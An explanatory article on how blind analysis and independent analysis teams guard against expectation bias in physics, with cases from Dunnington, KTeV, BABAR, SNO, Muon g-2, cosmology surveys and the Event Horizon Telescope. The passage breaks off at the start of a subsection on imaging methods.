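# Blind analysis and independent teams as safeguards in large scientific collaborations

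## What problem are hidden results and separate teams meant to solve?

Scientists use blind analysis and independent teams to keep their expectations and mistakes out of a measurement. In a blind analysis, the analysts do not see the result until they have fixed their method. With independent teams, several groups analyse the same question and keep their choices and results from one another until each has finished. Particle physicists have used blind analysis more and more since about 1990, and the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio observatories, set up separate teams to make the first image of a black hole. Both procedures take extra time, but they are useful because the result of a large experiment depends on a long series of decisions, many of which could reasonably have gone another way.

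### From recorded events to a result

Suppose a theorist predicts a new particle that would show up in a detector at energies between 4 and 6 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of energy). The detector records a great many collisions, which physicists call events. Most are of no interest, so the analysts apply cuts, rules that keep some events and discard others. The range from 4 to 6 GeV, where the particle would appear, is the signal region. Ordinary processes also produce similar-looking events there, called the background. To estimate the number of background events, the analysts count events in the sidebands, the data just below 4 GeV and just above 6 GeV, and draw a curve across the signal region.

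If the estimate is 2,500 background events, the actual count will typically vary randomly by about the square root of that number, 50, which is called one sigma. A count of 2,650 would then be an excess of 150, or 3 sigma. Background alone would produce an excess at least that large about once in 740 repetitions of the experiment. Particle physicists treat 3 sigma as a hint and by convention require 5 sigma to claim a discovery.

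Sigma measures only random scatter. Suppose the analysts drew the curve between the sidebands slightly wrong, so that their background estimate is 2% too low. The signal region then holds 50 more events than they expect, which is only 1 sigma. With a hundred times as much data, the true background is about 250,000, sigma is about 500, and the same 2% mistake produces a spurious excess of 5,000 events, or 10 sigma. An error like this, which more data of the same sort does not reduce, is called a systematic error. Lund University's lecture slides *Statistical methods in Particle Physics* list wrong calibrations and poorly known backgrounds among the usual sources. In *Systematic Errors*, Barlow (2002) traced much bad practice to an ambiguity in the term, which physicists use both for an uncertainty and for a plain mistake. An analyst can widen the error bar to cover an uncertainty she has thought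 of, but not a mistake she has not noticed.

Every step in this chain leaves the analysts some freedom, most plainly in the choice of cuts. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, point out that a search is often about equally sensitive over a wide range of cut values, so the choice within that range is arbitrary. But the result changes with the cut, by roughly as much as the random scatter. The analysts also choose how wide to make the sidebands, how to correct for events the detector misses, which runs to discard because of equipment problems, and when to stop looking for mistakes.

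### How expectation gets in without dishonesty

Expectation bias is the tendency of a result to shift towards what the analysts expect or want. Klein and Roodman call it experimenter's bias and distinguish it from other systematic errors because nobody can estimate its size. It therefore can't be included in the error budget as an uncertain calibration can, and the only remedy is to work in a way that prevents it. Klein and Roodman admit that the evidence for such bias in published measurements is circumstantial. Inside Higher Ed quotes two advocates of blind analysis, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter, on motives as ordinary as wanting to support one's own theory, to be first, or to avoid publishing something odd.

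The subtlest way to bias a result is to tune cuts while watching the answer. Klein and Roodman give an example with 2,500 events in the signal region and ten cuts, each of which should keep 90% of them, so about 872 events should survive. If the analyst chooses each cut while watching the count, and each keeps on average 1% more events than it should, the surplus compounds to about 10.5% (1.01 to the tenth power). That is 91 extra events against a random scatter of about 30, so bias alone produces an apparent signal of roughly 3 sigma. They caution that a 1% bias in every cut is not easy to reach, and that an analyst would have to work hard at the tuning or start from a lucky upward fluctuation.

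A milder procedure still biases results. Oser's colloquium talk *Blind Analyses* (2010) describes an imaginary graduate student, Igor, who is searching for a particle between 4 and 6 GeV. Simulations indicate that he should cut on each of ten quantities at about 0.90, but they are too crude to distinguish between 0.88 and 0.92. For each quantity, he therefore picks the value in that range that gives the largest excess in the data. Oser ran this procedure on 1,000 simulated datasets that contained only background. Tuning raised the average excess from zero to 1.1 sigma, and the share of datasets with a false 3-sigma result from 0.2% to 4.5%. Every cut was within the range that the simulations supported, and Igor could have defended each one to a referee.

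In searches for very rare processes, the result may depend on one or two events, and the analyst can bias it simply by looking at them. Nearly every event has something unusual about it, as Klein and Roodman note, so there is always a plausible reason to discard one and an equally good reason to keep it. Cuts chosen to remove particular events give a stronger limit on the process than the data justify, while cuts chosen to keep particular events can create a false signal.

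Analysts also check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Harrison, in *Blind Analysis*, describes analysts who look for bugs or extra sources of systematic uncertainty only when a result fails to conform, or who wait for more data instead of publishing. Oser gives the example of a physicist who gets a strange value, spends two days on the code, and finds and fixes a real bug, after which the value agrees with the prediction. Every step was honest, but if the first value had looked ordinary, the bug would probably still be there. Real mistakes push results both ways, so an analyst who checks only when the value seems too high removes the mistakes that raised it and leaves the ones that lowered it.

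An old measurement of the pressure of light seems to fit this pattern. According to Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Nichols and Hull reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Two later researchers reworked the data and found a wrong constant, logarithms to base ten where the formula needed base *e*, and several mistakes with units. Correcting these left the result 10% from the theory. Jeng thinks Nichols and Hull would have rechecked their calculations if the mistakes had spoiled the agreement, which is plausible but a guess. Psychology provides firmer evidence that innocent errors tend to favour the expected result. In 1978 Rosenthal reviewed 21 studies, with about 140,000 observations in all, in which a machine and a human observer had recorded the same responses. About two-thirds of the human recording errors favoured the observer's own hypothesis,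 compared with the half expected from unbiased observers. Physicists can seldom tell at a glance whether a single data point supports their hypothesis, so the same bias probably enters their work later, in the calculations.

Stopping when a result looks right is the last route to bias, and Klein and Roodman think it is the most common in their field. They quote a post-mortem on early speed-of-light measurements, in which the investigator searches for errors until his value is close to the accepted one: "Then he stops!" Experiments have no definite end, so researchers must always judge when to publish, and that is easier when the value looks right. Einstein and de Haas made this mistake in 1915, when they measured a magnetic property of the electron that their theory put at 1. They got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. They knew that stray magnetic fields and alignment problems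 affected the apparatus, but in Oser's telling they believed they had these under control once the number agreed with the theory. Stopping can also bias data collection. The pea-plant ratios reported by Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, are suspiciously close to his theory, and one explanation is that he kept a running tally and stopped counting when it looked right.

### What many tries do to a false-alarm rate

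Even an analyst with no preferred result will find false signals if she looks often enough. Suppose she counts a result as interesting when pure noise would produce it only 5% of the time. If she takes ten independent looks at pure noise, the chance of no false alarm is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. With twenty looks it is 64%. In general, *n* independent tries at a false-alarm rate *p* give at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A stricter threshold reduces the effect but does not remove it. At 3 sigma, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 740 for one try and about 1 in 8 for a hundred independent tries.

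Igor's tries were not independent, because neighbouring cut values keep mostly the same events, and the formula overstates the chance of a false alarm when tries overlap. The safest way to find the true false-alarm rate is Oser's method of running the whole procedure, including the tuning, on simulated noise. In that test, Igor's modest tuning produced about as many false 3-sigma results as two dozen independent searches would have.

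The correction is easy when the number of tries is known, but it usually isn't. Analysts rarely log the cut values they tried and dropped, and a published paper describes only the final version. Oser gives an example with 200 researchers who each test one drug. One finds an effect at the 99.9% confidence level and publishes, while the other 199 find nothing and don't publish. The chance of at least one false alarm at that level among 199 useless drugs is 18%, but someone who read only the published paper would put the chance of a false alarm at 0.1%. Expectations make this worse because they determine which of the many tries an analyst regards as correct.

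### Dunnington's unmeasured angle

Around 1932 the American physicist Frank Dunnington kept himself from knowing his own result while he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. According to Oser, earlier experimenters had obtained widely discrepant values for this ratio. In Dunnington's apparatus it was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector. Roodman (2003) reports in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that Dunnington asked his machinist to choose an arbitrary angle of around 340 degrees. He took his data and worked out his corrections without knowing the exact angle, and measured it accurately only when the analysis was complete and he was ready to publish.

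The trick worked because the angle entered the calculation only at the final step. A difference of one degree in 340 changes the ratio by about 0.3%, more than three times the error Dunnington eventually quoted. As long as the true angle might be a degree off, he could not tell whether a correction was bringing him closer to an earlier value. Kinsler (1934) gives Dunnington's result as 1.7571 with an error of 0.0015, in units equivalent to 10^11 coulombs per kilogram. The modern value in ProofWiki's *Electron Charge to Mass Ratio* is 1.7588, so his result was off by slightly more than his quoted error, about what one would expect if he estimated that error honestly.

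Dunnington gave his reason at the end of his paper: "It is easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value." An experimenter cannot alter nature, he went on, but he can look for the corrections and refinements that happen to push the result the way he wants. This covers most of the mechanisms above, since each correction might be valid on its own and the bias comes from which ones the experimenter looks for.

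### Hundreds of analysts and one number

Dunnington had one apparatus and knew every part of it except the one he had chosen not to know. Physics then moved to larger experiments. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025) credits Luis Alvarez's work with bubble chambers at Berkeley in the 1950s with creating an industrial style of research that became standard in particle physics. In a modern collaboration with hundreds of members, one group calibrates the detector, another writes the simulation, and a third maintains the software that turns raw signals into particle tracks. No member can check every step, so the people who finally count events take most of this work on trust.

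Every member can look at the final number and ask whether it seems reasonable. A wildly implausible value is good evidence of a mistake, and Klein and Roodman allow that checking whether an answer makes sense is a sound habit. Roodman therefore goes a little too far in objecting that the number, and its agreement with earlier measurements or with theory, contains no real information about whether the analysts did the work correctly. The harm comes from concluding that a plausible value is free of mistakes. A large group is prone to this error because plausibility is the one test that all its members can apply, and because they have mostly learnt the same theory and remember the same earlier results.

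A large collaboration also has more chances to find a false signal. If a hundred members each make one independent search of pure noise at a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will find something, and that person may bring it to the next meeting in good faith. Correction from outside is also slow, because other groups may not soon repeat an experiment that takes years of work and a great deal of money. Klein and Roodman warn that a biased result may stand for many years and send others down unproductive paths, or even lead them to build a new experiment.

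### Hiding the answer, or hiding the teams

Blinding, or blind analysis, means hiding the result, or the data that determine it, from the analysts until the method is final. The purpose is to stop a result from influencing the choices that produce it. MacCoun and Perlmutter's definition, quoted by Christensen, requires analysts to make all their decisions and debug all their programs before anyone reveals the relevant results. In the search between 4 and 6 GeV, the analysts would set their cuts and estimate the background while a filter hid the signal region. They would look at that region only at an agreed moment, called unblinding. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, a post on the use of the method in psychology, divides the work between a data manager, who does the hiding, and an analyst.

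Blind analysis can be confused with the double-blind trials used in medicine. MacCoun told Stanford News that a double-blind trial keeps patients and experimenters from knowing who receives the real treatment, whereas blind analysis keeps the people who work on the data from knowing what it will show. He added that analysts may continue their analysis after unblinding, but they must report any further work as "post-blind", and readers should give it less credence.

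Independent teams analyse the same question without seeing each other's choices or results, then compare answers at the end. Each team writes or selects its own code, sets its own cuts and makes its own background estimate, and can normally see its own answer throughout. Working separately stops one group's habits and mistakes from reaching the others, and the spread among the final answers gives some idea of how much the result depends on who did the analysis.

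The two safeguards catch different errors. If one team applies a correction with the wrong sign, blinding does not expose the mistake, because the team can carry it through to unblinding. A separate team will probably not repeat it, so the two results will disagree. If everyone expects a signal between 4 and 6 GeV, two separate teams that watch their counts may both tune their analyses until they find a small excess, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Blinded teams cannot do this because the counts are hidden. Neither safeguard helps if both teams use the same faulty calibration. This is a shared error, a mistake that several teams make because they have data, tools, training or assumptions in common.

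Physicists sometimes propose running several parallel analyses instead of blinding. Klein and Roodman reject this because, although parallel analyses are powerful for finding errors, blinding prevents the bias much more directly. Oser objects that the first analysis may be wrong, and the second group may consider itself finished once it gets the same answer. This objection applies fully only when the second group knows the first group's number, so the teams must keep their results separate as well as their methods. Even then, both groups can stop at a value they remember from a textbook. A collaboration can prevent this too by blinding each team and letting the teams compare answers only after all of them have settled their methods.

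## How does a physics experiment hide its result from its own analysts?

Dunnington could hide a single angle because he needed it only in his last calculation. Analysts in a modern experiment use nearly every property of their detector all the time, so they have to hide something else. Depending on the measurement, they hide the events that could contain the signal, add an unknown number to the answer, withhold most of the data, or mix in fake events. Klein and Roodman recommend hiding as little as possible, because hiding more makes the analysts' ordinary checks slower and harder.

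### Hiding the signal region

The simplest method is to hide the data where a signal would appear, which suits a search for a rare process that physicists can describe in advance. Klein and Roodman trace its modern use to E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York around 1990. E791 looked for a kaon (a short-lived particle) decaying into a muon and an electron, which the standard theory of particle physics does not predict. Together, the muon and electron would have the mass of the kaon and almost no momentum sideways to the beam. The collaboration drew a box around that combination of values and hid the events inside. It tuned its criteria for selecting events on those with too much sideways momentum to be signal, then opened the box and found it empty, so it published an upper limit on how often the decay happens.

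Harrison describes a filter that removes every event in the signal region from the analysts' files and plots. The analysts simulate the signal to learn what fraction of it each cut keeps, and they count events in the sidebands to learn how much background each cut leaves. They then choose the cuts with the best expected result, for instance the largest ratio of signal to the square root of signal plus background. The filter covers a slightly wider area than the final signal region, so that poorly measured signal events near the edges stay hidden and the analysts can still adjust the boundary, though only inwards.

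Analysts can also inadvertently tune cuts to random fluctuations in the sidebands, which would make the background look smaller than it is. Harrison's remedy is to choose the cuts with half of the sideband and simulated events and use the other half to estimate the background and the share of signal that survives. The filter is a few lines of code that the analysts could delete, so the blinding depends on a rule that they need permission to remove it.

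According to Klein and Roodman, the method requires analysts to know where the signal would appear and to be able to estimate the background there without using the hidden events.

Suppose the sidebands predict 10 background events in the signal region, and the analysts find 18 at unblinding. The square-root rule gives a sigma of about 3.2, so the surplus of 8 looks like 2.5 sigma. But with such small numbers, large upward fluctuations are more common than that rule suggests. The exact calculation, which uses the Poisson distribution for random counts, gives a 1.4% chance of 18 or more events from background alone, or about 2.2 sigma. The analysts would publish this as a mildly interesting result.

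If they had been able to see the 18 events while choosing their cuts, they might have tried several reasonable variations and found one that lowered the predicted background from 10 to 6 but happened to keep 15 of the 18 events. The chance of background producing 15 or more events when 6 are expected is 0.14%, or about 3.0 sigma. That is once in 700 experiments, compared with once in 70 for the original cuts on the same data.

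If all 18 events are background, a cut that keeps 60% of the background should keep about 11 of them. It will keep 15 or more about 3% of the time, so an analyst who tries twenty independent cuts of this kind has an even chance of finding one that does. Blind analysts might have chosen the same cut for its effect on the sidebands, and then 15 events would have been a valid 3-sigma result. But they would usually have got about 11 events, or 1.7 sigma.

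### The Higgs search in 2012

When physicists search for a new particle of unknown mass, they don't know which region of the data to hide. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, had this problem with the Higgs boson because the standard theory predicted almost everything about the particle except its mass.

The data the researchers had collected by the end of 2011 contained hints of a bump at about 125 GeV. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* describes how they then handled new data. They hid the range of masses around the bump and used the rest of the data to check that their model was accurate enough. They also fixed their selection procedures and had them approved before anyone looked at the hidden region. Then they opened it, applied the same model and found the bump again.

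The 2011 hint of the Higgs boson was weak evidence by itself because it came from a search over a wide range of masses. The 2012 data tested one mass region that the physicists had chosen beforehand. They could not have tuned their cuts to the new events in that region because they had not seen them. The 2011 events lacked this protection, since everyone had already seen them. An unblinded analysis would also have found the Higgs boson eventually, given enough data, but hiding the region added confidence in the result when the signal was only just strong enough to claim.

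### Hiding the final number

Many experiments measure a quantity instead of looking for a rare event. KTeV, an experiment at the Fermilab particle physics laboratory near Chicago, measured ε′/ε, a very small difference between how matter and antimatter behave in kaon decays. The value comes from comparing how often two types of kaon decay into charged and into neutral particles. Millions of events contribute to it, so there was no small region of data to hide.

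KTeV hid the number itself. As Klein and Roodman explain, the fitting program reported

hidden value = *s* × (ε′/ε) + *C*

where *C* was a random constant, the hidden offset, and *s* was randomly either +1 or −1. The program drew both from a random-number generator and kept them fixed. The experimenters chose the seed that started the generator but did not see what it produced.

Suppose, in units of one ten-thousandth, that the true result of the fit is 20, *C* is 35 and *s* is −1. The analysts see 35 − 20 = 15. They then improve a correction, which raises the true result to 23 and lowers the number they see to 12. They can tell that the correction changes the result by 3 units and judge whether that is reasonable, but they cannot tell whether it moved the result towards the theory or away from it. There was a real temptation to steer the result, because two earlier experiments disagreed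 by about 2.5 sigma and theoretical estimates ranged from a few units to perhaps 15.

The offset has to be large enough to hide the answer. KTeV wanted to measure ε′/ε to within 1 or 2 units, and it drew the offset *C* from a bell curve with a width of about 60. If the width had been 3, the analysts would have known the answer to within a few units and could have steered the result towards a value they favoured.

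The analysts could still see almost everything except the final ratio. They could compare data with simulation, count events of each type and see the uncertainty of the fit, which an offset doesn't change. KTeV removed the hidden sign early because the analysts needed to know the direction of each change to evaluate their systematic errors fully.

KTeV also ran two analyses in parallel, and Harrison reports that each had its own random choices, so neither could influence the other. Once both were complete, the two groups switched to the same *s* and *C*. The shared offset cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, so the groups could see how far apart their results were without learning either answer. KTeV unblinded the result one week before announcing it and did not change the analysis during that week.

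Analysts can see a result in a plot even when the fitting program hides the number. BABAR, an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, measured a difference between the decay times of B mesons and those of their antimatter counterparts. Anyone who plotted the two sets of times could see the difference, so in the plots BABAR flipped the times of one set and shifted both sets by a hidden amount. It also banned analysts from drawing the fitted curve over the data, because the curve would have shown the difference clearly, and let them plot only the gaps between the curve and the data. Roodman adds that the collaboration later found it easier to plot the two sets together, so that the difference cancelled.

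Experimenters can also give the hidden value to someone outside the group. In 1985 a group at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether gravity follows Newton's inverse-square law at short distances. According to Klein and Roodman, the group knew the weight of one 43-gram test mass only to 1%, although it was looking for deviations as small as one part in ten thousand. One person outside the collaboration knew the exact value and kept it secret until the analysis was finished. This is a stronger safeguard than an offset in the group's own software because the analysts can't find the value by reading the code.

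### Working on a small share of the data

In some experiments, analysts first see only a small part of the data. They use it to choose the cuts, calibrations and background estimates, which they then apply unchanged to the rest. The method works because random fluctuations differ from one sample to the next, so a cut that happens to favour false signals in one sample has no tendency to do so in another.

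Klein and Roodman list several versions. E888, another Brookhaven experiment, hid its signal region but opened 10% of the data inside it. The MiniBooNE neutrino experiment used a hidden region and also opened 0.5% of its data. LIGO, which detects gravitational waves, tuned one search on a 10% sample and left that sample out of the final result.

Including the data used to tune the cuts in the final count can bias the result. Igor, the imaginary student in the previous section, gained 1.1 sigma on average by tuning his cuts on noise. If he had tuned them on 10% of the data and then included that part in the final count, the false excess in the whole sample would have been about 0.35 sigma. With 30%, it would have been 0.6 sigma. Klein and Roodman advise discarding the tuning data if they make up more than about 30% of the whole sample.

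A sample can also be too small to constrain the background well. If analysts find no background events in a 10% sample, the true average for a sample of that size could be as high as 3 at 95% confidence, so the other 90% of the data might contain 27. The sample also has to represent the whole run. Analysts who looked only at periods when the detector was busy, for instance, would tune their cuts to unusual conditions.

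This method prevents tuning to random noise, but not much else. The analysts still see a rough answer in their sample, so they can look for corrections that push it in the expected direction, and those corrections will affect the full dataset just as much. But Klein and Roodman consider it the only one of these methods that is easy to apply when searching for a new particle that could have any mass.

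### Adding fake events

When the result is a count of events that the analysts have to examine closely, the experimenters can hide it by deliberately making the count itself wrong. Hiding a region of the data would keep the analysts from examining the events, and an offset cannot disguise a number that anyone can get by counting.

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) in Canada measured how many neutrinos of a certain type reach the Earth from the Sun. Some of them free a neutron in the detector's tank of heavy water, and the number of neutrons gives the number of neutrinos. Cosmic-ray muons also free neutrons, so SNO normally discarded all data from the 20 seconds after a muon. Klein and Roodman describe how SNO used these neutrons to blind its analysis. It kept the data from a short gap in the 20 seconds, close to the few thousandths of a second that a neutron usually takes to be captured,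 and hid the gap's position and length from the collaboration. This added an unknown number of unwanted neutrons to the data, roughly as many as the neutrinos were expected to produce. Because they were real neutrons recorded by the detector, the analysts could not pick them out as they might have picked out a poor simulation.

Adding extra events alone would have left a clue, because the true count could never be larger than the count analysts saw. If that count were surprisingly low, they would know something was wrong and search harder for lost events than for background. SNO therefore also removed an unknown fraction of all events, between 20% and 40%. Shortly before publication, it undid both changes and repeated the fits. The blind result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, compared with 5.09 million in SNO's earlier measurement. The analysts all knew the earlier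 figure, but could not have steered their result towards it because of the hidden changes.

LUX, an underground detector that searched for dark matter, avoided hiding a region of its data because a few stray particles always get through the shielding, and its scientists needed to see all the data to find them and learn what they look like. Symmetry reports that LUX scientists who were not working on the analysis instead added simulated events that looked like dark matter, a procedure called salting, and revealed which events were fake after the analysis was complete. LIGO has done something similar with simulated gravitational waves.

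### Muon g-2: a secret clock and five teams

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab combined an outside keyholder, hidden offsets and independent teams. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. The number *g* describes the magnet's strength and would be exactly 2 in the simplest theory, but short-lived particles that appear and vanish around the muon raise it slightly. The experiment measured half of the excess, *a* = (*g* − 2)/2, which is about 0.00117. An undiscovered particle could change this value.

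The analysts had two well-known numbers to aim for, the theoretical prediction of *a* and an earlier Brookhaven measurement that was precise to 0.54 parts per million. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) reports a gap of 2.4 parts per million between them.

To measure *a*, the experimenters stored muons in a ring-shaped magnet about 14 metres across. A muon's spin turns relative to its direction of travel about 229,000 times a second. Muons soon decay and emit positrons, and the number of high-energy positrons that reach the detectors rises and falls at the same rate. Other members of the collaboration measured the magnetic field from the frequency at which protons in water precess, or wobble, in it. The ratio of the two frequencies, multiplied by constants known from other experiments, gives *a*.

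Calculating the muon's magnetic anomaly, *a*, requires two frequencies, and the Brookhaven experiment used this to hide its result. According to the review *Muon g-2*, no member was allowed to work on both frequencies, and each analyst added a concealed offset to their own results. Fermilab went further and hid the exact rate of the master clock that its positron detectors relied on. The clock's nominal rate was 40 million ticks a second, but Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* explains that in March 2018 two of the laboratory's scientists from outside the collaboration set it to a frequency that only they knew.

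The muon experiment's clock ran slow by an amount the analysts did not know. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri et al., 2026) gives the range as 39.997 to 39.999 million ticks a second, or 25 to 75 parts per million below the normal rate. A slow clock makes every measured frequency look too high by the same proportion. The range was 50 parts per million wide, about twenty times the gap between theory and the Brookhaven result, so the analysts could study every feature of the data without knowing whether their measurement was approaching the theoretical value or Brookhaven's.

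The clock sat in a covered, locked crate that the collaboration could not access. Fermilab scientists from outside the experiment checked it every week. A second secret clock, stabilised separately, let the collaboration monitor the first for drift. Combining the two signals shows a change in either clock without revealing either frequency.

The clock hid the answer from everyone, but all the analysis teams used data from the same clock, so they could still have compared their numbers and drifted towards a common value. Each team therefore added a software offset too. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes the method used for the first run. A team chose a secret phrase, and a standard program turned it into a random shift of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction. The same phrase always gave the same shift, so the team could repeat its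 fits for years without seeing the shift. A determined analyst could presumably have worked it out from the phrase and the program. The software offset was a precaution against unconscious bias and relied on the analysts' restraint, which the locked clock did not.

For the last and largest set of data, collected from 2020 to 2023, five teams analysed the muon frequency. Four of them identified individual positrons, with three different methods between them, while the fifth used the total energy in the detectors and did not need to separate one positron from another. Two more teams, with separate code and software blinding, worked out the magnetic field. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, and the 2026 report give the order in which the collaboration then removed the blinding:

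1. Each team completed its analysis, including its cross-checks and its estimates of systematic error, with its own offset still in place.
2. Independent reviewers examined the details of each analysis and its error estimates.
3. The teams replaced their separate offsets with a common one, which they still did not know. They could now compare results directly, and the comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the final average. Fixing them changed those results by a few parts per billion.
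4. The collaboration completed and froze every other part of the calculation.
5. The outsiders' secret clock frequency came last, and with it the answer.

The final step, unblinding, required a unanimous decision, according to the conference abstract *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2*. The collaboration followed this process for each of its three results. Magnetics Magazine's *Game Changer* dates the first unblinding to a teleconference on 25 February. Until then, the physicists could plot their findings only on a graph whose axes had slightly uncertain scales. The last unblinding meeting was on 20 May 2025, according to a talk by Lusiani (2025).

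Step 4 included corrections to the experiment's earlier results. With more data and new measurements, the collaboration found that it had to treat three effects differently, one of them because of a sign error that the earlier blind analyses had missed. Together, the corrections moved the second result by 98 parts per billion, almost half of its published uncertainty. The collaboration settled them before it unblinded the new data. If it had waited, the analysts would have known whether each correction brought the old and new results closer together, and that might have influenced whether they accepted it.

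The final value, from all six years of data, is *a* = 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Mainz University's *Muon g-2 collaboration announces most precise measurement of the anomalous magnetic moment* (2025) notes that the original goal was 140. The three separate results, with uncertainties of 460, 210 and 139 parts per billion after the corrections, agree well with one another and with Brookhaven's result. This agreement is much more convincing because the secret clock prevented analysts from aiming for it.

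The theoretical prediction, however, changed. After the first Fermilab result in 2021, the combined measurements differed from the old prediction by 4.2 sigma. In 2025 the theorists published a new prediction, which uses a different method for its most uncertain part and agrees with the measurement. Analysts who had adjusted their corrections to match the old prediction would have ended up with the wrong value.

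### Blinding a map of the universe

Cosmology surveys have no signal region to hide, because every galaxy contributes a little to the result. The Dark Energy Survey, which measures the shapes of galaxies, and DESI (the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument), which measures their distances, both study how the universe expands and how matter clumps together. Adding an offset to the final fit is not enough to hide their results, because experienced cosmologists can infer much of the answer from the intermediate plots and know what earlier surveys found.

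A survey can instead change the data so that they describe a slightly different universe. For example, matter between us and a distant galaxy bends the galaxy's light and slightly stretches its image. Surveys average this stretching over many galaxies to measure how clumped the matter is. If someone outside the analysis multiplies every measured stretch by a hidden factor of 1.05, the analysts will infer roughly 5% too much clumping. Their internal checks still work, because measurements from two halves of the sky that agreed before the change will agree after it.

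A survey of galaxy distances can similarly hide its result by altering each galaxy's redshift, the amount by which the expansion of the universe has stretched the galaxy's light. Galaxies are slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and cosmologists use that distance as a ruler to trace the expansion. If a hidden rule gives every galaxy the redshift it would have in a universe that expanded slightly differently, that distance still shows up in the map, but analysts infer the wrong expansion history from it.

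The altered catalogue has to describe a universe that could exist. Otherwise the analysts would find that their models fit badly, and they would spend months looking for a fault that somebody had introduced deliberately. The person who keeps the unaltered catalogue and the hidden factor can reverse the alteration, and the analysts must not have another copy of the original to compare with the altered one.

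Symmetry reports on a workshop where scientists planned how to analyze images from the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, then under construction in Chile. One idea was to distort the images of galaxies before they even entered the analysis software. The participants concluded that every experiment needs its own blinding design, and that each design must leave the analysts enough information to do their job.

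### The review before unblinding

A collaboration normally treats unblinding as a formal decision, and Klein and Roodman recommend that a wider group make it instead of the analysts. The analysts want to see their result, and unblinding cannot be undone.

Harrison describes how analysts at BABAR presented their work to a group of colleagues before unblinding a search for a rare decay. They explained how they had chosen the cuts and measured the background. They also stated how many background events they expected in the signal region, what fraction of signal events would survive the cuts, the sensitivity they expected and their estimate of the systematic errors. All these numbers can be worked out without opening the signal region, and writing them down first means that nobody can adjust them afterwards without the others noticing.

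The reviewers could ask for changes, which the analysts made while still blind. Once satisfied, the reviewers gave permission to unblind, which for a simple search meant only counting the events in the region. For an important result, BABAR might announce the date and time to the whole collaboration, and members might gather in a public computer room to watch someone run the program. Roodman says that the collaboration had reservations about blind analysis at first but later made it standard practice.

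Reviewers also need to decide in advance what will happen if the signal region contains something unexpected. Klein and Roodman consider a case where the events inside are obviously background that the analysts forgot to cut. The collaboration can keep the events and count them as background, which gives a weaker result, or it can apply the missing cut and work out how much this late decision affects the statistics. It must not adjust the cuts to keep or reject particular events.

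In Klein and Roodman's view, a blind analysis does not oblige anyone to publish a result they know to be wrong, provided the paper identifies the changes made after unblinding. The Irvine gravity group separated its work before and after unblinding more strictly. It improved its analysis after learning the exact mass and later published the improvements, but it also published the result it had obtained before making them.

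## How did the Event Horizon Telescope's four teams make the first black hole image?

The Event Horizon Telescope relied on separate teams because an image, unlike a number or a block of data, is hard to hide from the people who must judge it as they build it. In April 2017 its radio telescopes observed the centre of M87, a galaxy about 55 million light-years away, where astronomers expected a black hole of several billion solar masses. Four teams made images from the same data without communicating with one another, and the collaboration published the result in April 2019.

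### Why a few telescopes leave many possible pictures

A black hole bends the light from the glowing gas around it, so theorists expected to see a dark patch, called the shadow, inside a bright ring. For the black hole in M87, they expected a shadow between 19 and 38 microarcseconds across, depending on its mass. A microarcsecond is a degree divided by 3.6 billion, and an orange on the Moon would appear about 40 microarcseconds across from Earth.

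The smallest angle a telescope can resolve is roughly the wavelength it observes divided by its diameter (Guzzardi, 2026, *Imaging a black hole shadow through the Event Horizon Telescope*). At the collaboration's wavelength of 1.3 millimetres, seeing details of 25 microarcseconds would take a dish almost 11,000 kilometres wide. Astronomers instead use interferometry, in which telescopes on different continents record the same source at the same moment, timed by atomic clocks, and a computer later combines the recordings. The distance between two telescopes then replaces the dish's diameter in the formula.

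At any moment, a pair of telescopes measures how strongly the source's brightness matches one pattern of parallel stripes, and where those stripes lie. The further apart the telescopes are, the narrower the stripes. Measurements for every stripe width and direction would determine the picture completely, but only seven telescopes observed M87: two in Chile, two in Hawaii, and one each in Arizona, Mexico and Spain. These five places form ten pairs. As the Earth turns, each pair's separation changes as seen from M87, so the pair samples a series of patterns during the night, but the telescopes never sample most of the possible patterns.

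As a simplified example, suppose a strip of sky has four patches, and the telescopes show only that the total brightness is 8 and that the first and third patches together are as bright as the second and fourth. A uniform strip with brightnesses 2, 2, 2, 2 fits, and so does 4, 4, 0, 0, with all the light on one side. Even 6, 2, −2, 2 fits, although nothing in the sky has negative brightness. Measuring the same two quantities more accurately would not distinguish the first two pictures. The imager has to add an assumption, such as a rule that brightness cannot be negative, a limit on the area the source can occupy, or a preference for smooth pictures.

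Errors at the telescopes further reduce the usable information. Unsteady air delays the incoming waves, and a badly pointed dish records too weak a signal. The Mexican telescope was the least predictable, because it observed M87 in the evening, while heat from the day was still distorting its dish. Analysts can cancel many of these errors by combining measurements. If air over Arizona delays the signal, it shifts the stripes from the Arizona-Mexico pair one way and those from the Chile-Arizona pair the other way by the same amount. Adding the shifts around the triangle of Arizona, Mexico and Chile removes the error. Astronomers call this sum a closure phase, and a similar ratio of four signal strengths, the closure amplitude, removes errors in strength. Combining measurements also loses some information, because seven telescopes form 21 pairs, but these yield only 15 independent closure phases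 and 14 independent closure amplitudes.

Analysts can recover some of the rest by self-calibration. They make a provisional image, work out what errors each telescope must have introduced if that image were right, correct the data and make a new image. Several rounds usually improve the image, but they also allow expectation bias, because an early guess about the source changes the data the analyst uses to test it.

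### Two ways to fill the gaps

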